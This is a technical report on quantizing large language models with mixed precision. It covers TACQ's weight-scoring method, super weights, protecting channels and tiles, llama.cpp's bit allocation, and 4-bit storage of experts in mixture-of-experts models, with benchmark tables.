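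A fair test would start with a standard 4-bit model that already quantizes weights in groups of 128. In Llama-3-8B, raising five traced feed-forward layers to 8 bits would add about 0.5 bits per weight across the model. Reducing the group size to 32 everywhere would add almost as much, 0.47 bits. The test would compare these two options with raising five randomly chosen feed-forward layers to 8 bits and with raising the first four complete blocks to 8 bits, which would also add 0.5 bits. Researchers would give each version every factual question that the original model answered correctly, then count the correct answers regained, those newly lost, and how many of the remaining failures were false answers instead of abstentions.

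## Giving more bits to single weights and matrices, and what released models do

Extra precision can go to single weights or matrices instead of whole layers. Keeping about one weight in 300 at 16 bits adds only 0.1 bits per weight on average. When the other weights are stored at 2 or 3 bits, this can preserve much of a model's accuracy if the method picks the right weights to keep. Some of the most important weights are in early feed-forward layers, but their importance seems to have little to do with facts. Developers of released models also vary precision between matrices, and in the largest models they often give the feed-forward weights the fewest bits.

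### Keeping single weights at 16 bits

Two methods from 2023, SpQR and SqueezeLLM, keep less than 1% of a model's weights at 16 bits and round the rest. According to Xiao and colleagues, SpQR selects these weights using GPTQ's estimate of how much rounding each one would change its layer's output, while SqueezeLLM selects about 0.4% of the model's weights by size and another 0.05% by how strongly they affect the whole model's loss.

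The software has to store the position of each protected weight as well as its value, which takes about 32 bits in total. If a share r of the weights is protected and the rest take N bits, then

bits per weight = N × (1 − r) + 32 × r

With N = 2 and r = 0.35%, the average is 2.1. In Llama-3-8B, that share amounts to about 24 million weights.

Xiao and colleagues' method, Task-Circuit Quantization (TACQ), chooses weights by adapting attribution patching, a gradient-based approximation of activation patching. It scores weights instead of internal states, and compares the original model with a rounded copy instead of a clean prompt with a corrupted one. The disturbance is therefore the actual rounding error rather than artificial noise, which removes one mismatch between causal tracing and compression.

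The gradient gives the slope of the loss for each weight, meaning how fast the loss changes as the weight changes. If rounding moves a weight from w to w′, then

loss after rounding ≈ loss before + slope × (w′ − w)

The size of the last term estimates the harm from rounding that weight. But w′ comes from a trial run, and the final rounded values differ slightly once the protected weights are taken out. A weight that happened to land near an allowed value in the trial would score almost zero, even if the model depended on it heavily. TACQ therefore also multiplies by the size of the weight:

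score = |w| × |slope| × |w′ − w|

Multiplying a weight by the slope estimates the harm from deleting that weight. The table gives scores for three invented weights when the allowed values are −1.0, −0.5, 0 and 0.5.

| Weight | Rounded | Change | Slope | Slope × change | Weight × slope | TACQ score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 4.0 | 0.08 | 1.92 | 0.038 |
| 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.040 |
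| 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.112 |

If only one weight could stay at 16 bits, TACQ would keep the weight with value 0.70. Ranking by slope times change would keep 0.20, and ranking by weight times slope would keep 0.48, which rounding barely changes.

In a fully trained model, the slopes used in this estimate average out to roughly zero over many texts, because training has already made the small changes that would lower the average loss. TACQ avoids this cancellation by taking the absolute value of the slope on each text before averaging. The resulting score measures how strongly the loss on individual texts reacts to the weight, but it no longer predicts the change in average loss.

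### Results at 2 and 3 bits

Xiao and colleagues tested TACQ on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, keeping about 0.35% of the weights at 16 bits and rounding the rest with GPTQ. SliM-LLM, the strongest competing method, gives some groups of columns one bit more than the target bit width and others one bit less. All the methods used calibration data from the same benchmark as the test.

| | MMLU, 2 bits | GSM8K, 2 bits | MMLU, 3 bits | GSM8K, 3 bits |
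|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTQ | 26.8% | 2.9% | 56.3% | 52.0% |
| SpQR | 25.9% | 1.2% | 58.7% | 55.0% |
| SqueezeLLM | 26.3% | 2.1% | 59.7% | 50.0% |
| SliM-LLM | 34.8% | 20.1% | 62.0% | 66.2% |
| TACQ | 49.2% | 36.1% | 63.3% | 67.1% |
| Full precision | 66.5% | 73.5% | 66.5% | 73.5% |

TACQ used 2.1 and 3.1 bits per weight, slightly fewer than SpQR, SqueezeLLM and SliM-LLM. At 2.1 bits it kept 58% of the original model's margin over guessing on MMLU, compared with 24% for SliM-LLM. At 3.1 bits it kept 92%, only about a point more than SliM-LLM. On Spider, where the model writes database queries, TACQ scored 21.9% at 2 bits, while every other method scored close to zero.

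The comparison puts SpQR at a disadvantage because its groups of 16 weights take so much memory that it had to use a base of 1 bit. Xiao and colleagues also compared SpQR and TACQ with the same small groups, and TACQ still did better. They did not test GPTQ with groups of 128, a grouping that would take about as much memory as the protected weights.

A 2-bit model may be a poor use of memory even if it outscores other 2-bit models. Qwen2.5-32B, quantized to 2.1 bits with TACQ, scored 72.5% on MMLU and took less memory than the full-precision Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 73.9%. But at 8 bits the 7B model would take about 8 gigabytes, roughly as much as the 2-bit 32B model, and good 8-bit quantization loses almost no accuracy.

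None of these scores measures how often a model hallucinates. MMLU is multiple-choice and has no option to abstain, and GSM8K and Spider test calculation and coding more than stored facts.

### Which part of the score matters

To find out what each factor contributes, Xiao and colleagues replaced the score and left the rest of the method unchanged.

| Score used to choose weights | MMLU, 2 bits | MMLU, 3 bits |
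|---|---|---|
| Weight size | 33.0% | 59.8% |
| Slope, with positive and negative values cancelling | 34.2% | 61.7% |
| Absolute slope | 42.7% | 62.1% |
| Weight size × absolute slope | 47.9% | 63.3% |
| Absolute slope × change from rounding | 47.8% | 63.2% |
| All three factors | 49.2% | 63.9% |

Choosing by size alone did badly, as it did in the AWQ and pruning experiments. Weight times slope, an ordinary measure of importance that needs no information about rounding, came within 1.3 points of the full score at 2 bits. The comparison with a rounded copy, the part adapted from interpretability, therefore added little.

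This is probably because most weights are close to zero, and many of them round to exactly zero at 2 bits. Rounding changes each of those weights by its full size, so the two shorter scores are identical, as they are for the weight of 0.20 in the invented example.

### What the calibration text protects

TACQ's advantage depends heavily on its calibration data. Xiao and colleagues calibrated TACQ on three texts and tested each version on MMLU's humanities questions, where the original model scored 63.4%.

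| Calibration text | 2 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 31.2% | 56.5% |
| MMLU questions on science and mathematics | 37.6% | 59.9% |
| MMLU questions on humanities | 48.0% | 60.2% |

Science questions contain few facts about history or law, so if they help on humanities questions, they probably do so by protecting the weights that handle multiple-choice questions in general. At 3 bits, switching from Wikipedia to science questions brought nearly all of the improvement, so the gain is weak evidence that facts were protected. At 2 bits, humanities questions added another ten points, which could come from subject knowledge or from the style of those questions.

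When calibrated on ordinary Wikipedia text, the 2-bit model scored only about six points above guessing. This figure is more relevant to a general assistant, because its developer cannot calibrate on every fact users will ask about.

The choice of calibration text matters much less at 4 bits than at 3 bits. With GPTQ at 3 bits, the GSM8K score was 17.5% after calibration on web text and 52.0% after calibration on GSM8K problems. At 4 bits, the scores were 62.6% and 65.0%.

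### Super weights

A few weights matter so much that deleting one ruins the model. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found one to six of these "super weights" in each model they list. All were in down projections, mostly in early blocks.

Llama-7B has a single super weight, in its third block. Deleting it raised perplexity from 5.67 to 1,211 and lowered average accuracy on seven tests from 70.1% to 35.1%. Deleting 7,000 other very large weights instead, some of them larger than the super weight, lowered accuracy only to 69.2%.

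The damage is so large because the super weight produces an enormous value in one dimension of the residual stream. It does this by multiplying the unusually large coefficient of one neuron in the third block. Later blocks only add to the stream, so the value stays the same size until the end of the network, whatever the prompt. When Yu and colleagues deleted the weight but restored the large value by hand, the model regained about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the value explains much of the effect but not all.

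Without its super weight, the model assigns more probability to common words and punctuation. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original Llama-7B assigned "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without the weight, the most probable next word was "the", at 9.0%. The super weight can hardly store the fact that winters are cold, since the same weight is needed for every other answer too. Protecting it would prevent factual errors by keeping the model as a whole working.

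Rounding rarely deletes a super weight, but the weight's size can make rounding coarser for the rest of its group. Yu and colleagues therefore clipped the largest weights, rounded the matrix, and restored the super weight at 16 bits. This reduced the accuracy lost when simple 4-bit rounding used larger groups. Some existing methods protect super weights without specifically identifying them. AWQ multiplied Llama-7B's super weight by 12 before rounding, and SqueezeLLM kept it at 16 bits.

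### How general super weights are

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, deleted the published super weights from five models, and perplexity rose by orders of magnitude in all of them. In five other models, they deleted weights chosen by size alone, with no measurable effect. They conclude that super weights matter in some models but not in others. But Yu and colleagues found super weights by looking for spikes in the down projection's inputs and outputs, not by size, so the size ranking may have missed super weights in the second group.

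One of these results also shows that multiple-choice tests can miss severe damage to a model. Deleting OLMo-7B's super weights raised its perplexity from 9.6 to 42,024, which means it could no longer predict ordinary text. But it still answered 60.5% of questions correctly on a four-option science test, down from 73.3%.

Mixture-of-experts models seem to depend less on single weights. Wesel (2025), in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, found candidate super weights in every such model he tested, but only the Qwen3 model stopped writing coherent text when he deleted them. Its three super weights belong to one expert in each of three early layers, the same experts that *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* had identified as essential to the model. Wesel suspects that Qwen3's training lets its experts specialize more, but he did not test this.

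Whole neurons can be just as critical. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin (2026) reports that switching off 3 to 10 neurons is enough to destroy a model's language ability, and that nearly all of them are in down projections near the start or end of the network.

Super weights may help explain why extra bits in early blocks restore lost facts. In Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, the super weight is in the second block. Zhou and colleagues kept the second block and one other at 8 bits to recover lost facts in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The recovery could come from storing the super weight and its neighbouring weights more accurately, even if those blocks store none of the recovered facts. Testing the same lost facts with only the super weights kept at 16 bits would show how much of the recovery they account for.

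### Protecting channels

Hardware works fastest on regular blocks of numbers, and Yu and colleagues note that handling hundreds of thousands of scattered weights separately causes a significant delay. More recent methods therefore protect larger units.

In *Layer-Wise High-Impact Parameter Ratio Optimization*, Pham, Hoang and colleagues (2025) protect whole channels, storing the most important ones in 3 bits and the rest in 2. Using 3 bits instead of 16 lets them protect more channels in the same memory. Their software sets the protected share of each matrix, from 2% to 20%, taking into account how errors in matrices of the same block interact.

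On LLaMA-2-7B, average accuracy on five tests of common sense and science was 38.3% at 2 bits without protection. Protecting the same share of channels in every matrix raised it to 46.0%, and choosing the share separately for each matrix raised it to 48.3%, compared with 64.9% at full precision. Most of the gain therefore came from protecting some channels in every matrix. The matrices that often got a larger share include the value projections in attention, which Zhou and colleagues also found to be unusually sensitive when they measured lost facts.

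The paper's perplexity results also allow a comparison with smaller groups. OmniQuant is the method that Pham and colleagues use for the unprotected channels.

| LLaMA-2-7B | Bits per weight | WikiText-2 perplexity | C4 perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 16 | 5.47 | 6.97 |
| OmniQuant, one group per row | 2.00 | 37.37 | 90.64 |
| OmniQuant, groups of 64 | 2.24 | 9.62 | 12.72 |
| Protected channels, one group per row | 2.20 | 9.40 | 14.64 |
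| Protected channels, groups of 64 | 2.30 | 7.77 | 10.82 |

For about the same memory, protected channels did slightly better than smaller groups on WikiText-2 and clearly worse on C4. Pham and colleagues calibrated on WikiText-2, so C4 is the fairer test. Adding protected channels to a model that already had groups of 64 took only 0.06 more bits and improved both scores considerably. Part of that gain comes from a slower, more accurate rounding method for the protected channels, but selective protection still seems worth adding once the groups are small, at least at 2 bits. Pham and colleagues do not report how fast the compressed models run.

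### Protecting tiles

*TileQuant* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) focuses mainly on speed. It divides each matrix into tiles of 64 by 64 weights, keeps the most important tiles at 16 bits and stores the others at 8. Its more accurate version scores each tile by summing weight times slope over its weights, the same measure that did nearly as well as TACQ's full score. Because each tile is a regular block, a graphics processor can multiply it efficiently at either precision.

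With 1% of its tiles at 16 bits, Llama-3.2-3B produced up to 155 tokens per second, 2.66 times the original model's speed. Keeping 20% of the tiles at 16 bits slowed it by less than 4%. The speedup was smaller for long prompts with short answers. Zhang and colleagues also report 5.87 times the speed of GPTQ, but their GPTQ version ran at less than half the speed of the original model, so that figure mostly reflects slow GPTQ software.

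The accuracy results don't show whether protecting tiles preserves knowledge, because 8-bit rounding loses so little accuracy. The original model and the plain 8-bit version both scored 60.5% on MMLU, and the versions with protected tiles scored 60.6% and 61.1%. On questions about long documents, the version with 20% of tiles protected beat the original in 26 of 27 comparisons. There is no obvious reason for an approximation to beat the original so consistently, which suggests that something else differed between the two setups. Protecting tiles would be more useful for preserving facts if it worked equally well when the remaining weights were stored in 4 or 2 bits, but Zhang and colleagues did not test that.

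### What llama.cpp protects

Many people run compressed models in llama.cpp's formats. In the common 4-bit format Q4_K_M, the source file *llama-quant.cpp* assigns about 6 bits to the value projection in attention and the down projection in the feed-forward layer in some of the blocks. These are the first eighth of the blocks, the last eighth and every third block in between, or 16 of the 32 blocks in Llama-3-8B. The other matrices in each block stay at about 4 bits.

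For Llama-3-8B, this adds roughly 0.3 bits per weight, and the down projections account for over 90% of the increase. The rule is the closest common practice comes to giving feed-forward layers extra precision, but it covers only one of the three feed-forward matrices and picks blocks by position, without measuring where a particular model stores facts.

The programmers' comments give practical reasons for these choices. In the 70B Llama model, eight heads share the same value weights, so the value projection is an eighth the size of the query projection, and giving it extra bits improves accuracy with a "nearly negligible increase in model size". For models with eight experts, the code stores the key and value projections at 8 bits because this adds only about 128 megabytes. In simpler 4-bit and 5-bit formats, extra precision is meant to "guard against craziness in the first few ffn_down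 layers", the early down projections, where super weights are.

An earlier llama.cpp change, *Quantization improvements for k_quants* (2023), lowered perplexity with little increase in file size by giving more bits to the value and down projections of the first two blocks. For LLaMA-2, the 4-bit file grew by 0.8%, from 3.563 to 3.592 gigabytes, and perplexity fell from 6.00 to 5.91. The 2-bit file grew by 0.5%, and perplexity fell from 6.82 to 6.67.

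The improvement was much smaller for the first generation of LLaMA models. Super weights may explain this, because the extra bits protected the second block, which contains Llama-2-7B's super weight, but not the third, which contains the original Llama-7B's. Two models are too few to establish this, but the difference would be surprising if the extra bits helped mainly by preserving facts stored in the first two blocks.

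Researchers can test other choices with the same program. The manual distributed by Debian lists one option that stores every matrix in the same format and another that sets the precision of chosen matrices. A researcher could use these to give extra bits to layers identified by causal tracing, then compare that model with the standard mixture at the same file size.

### Experts at 4 bits

Large mixture-of-experts models are commonly stored with fewer bits per weight in their feed-forward networks than elsewhere, the reverse of the proposal. These networks, called experts, hold most of the weights. llama.cpp's MXFP4_MOE format for such models stores the experts at 4 bits and nearly everything else, including attention, at 8.

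Moonshot, a Chinese developer, released its open-weight model Kimi K2.6 with 4-bit weights. Hugging Face's *Kimi K2.6 GGUF* describes a llama.cpp file made to match that release. The file stores the experts at 4 bits and everything else at 8. It takes up 544 gibibytes, an average of 4.549 bits per weight.

The experts get fewer bits because they hold nearly all the weights, as a calculation from that average shows. llama.cpp's simple 4-bit and 8-bit formats take 4.5 and 8.5 bits per weight, including their scales. If a share s of the weights uses the 8-bit format, then 4.5 + 4 × s = 4.549, so s is about 1.2%. Storing that share at 8 bits instead of 4 adds about 6 gibibytes to the file, whereas storing the experts at 8 bits would add about 470. That larger increase would be hard to justify even if expert weights were somewhat more sensitive than attention weights.

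An expert's weights are probably less sensitive on average than attention weights, because the model uses them for only some tokens. Qwen3-30B-A3B activates 8 of its 128 experts for each token. If an expert weight is as sensitive as an attention weight when active, but is active for only one token in 16, its average sensitivity is a sixteenth as high. By Yoshida and Ichikawa's formula, it should then get ½ × log₂(16) = 2 fewer bits.

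However, an average over all text can hide a failure to recall rare facts. If a model needs one seldom-used expert to recall a museum's founding year, an error in that expert barely changes the average loss but may still change the answer. Testing for this would require asking about obscure facts rather than measuring perplexity.

Training also affects how well a model tolerates low precision. The Kimi file follows what its page calls the original QAT design, meaning that Moonshot used quantization-aware training for the experts. In Paudel and Sheshappanavar's experiments with small models, 4-bit weights trained this way held far more knowledge than weights rounded after training. A developer who trains with rounding can therefore store experts at 4 bits with much less damage than rounding a finished model to 4 bits would cause.

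When a user rounds a 16-bit model to 4 bits, the original weights still exist, and keeping some of them can bring back lost answers. But if the released weights are already 4-bit, storing them in 8 bits only makes the file larger. The developer would have to train the model differently to give it more precise experts.
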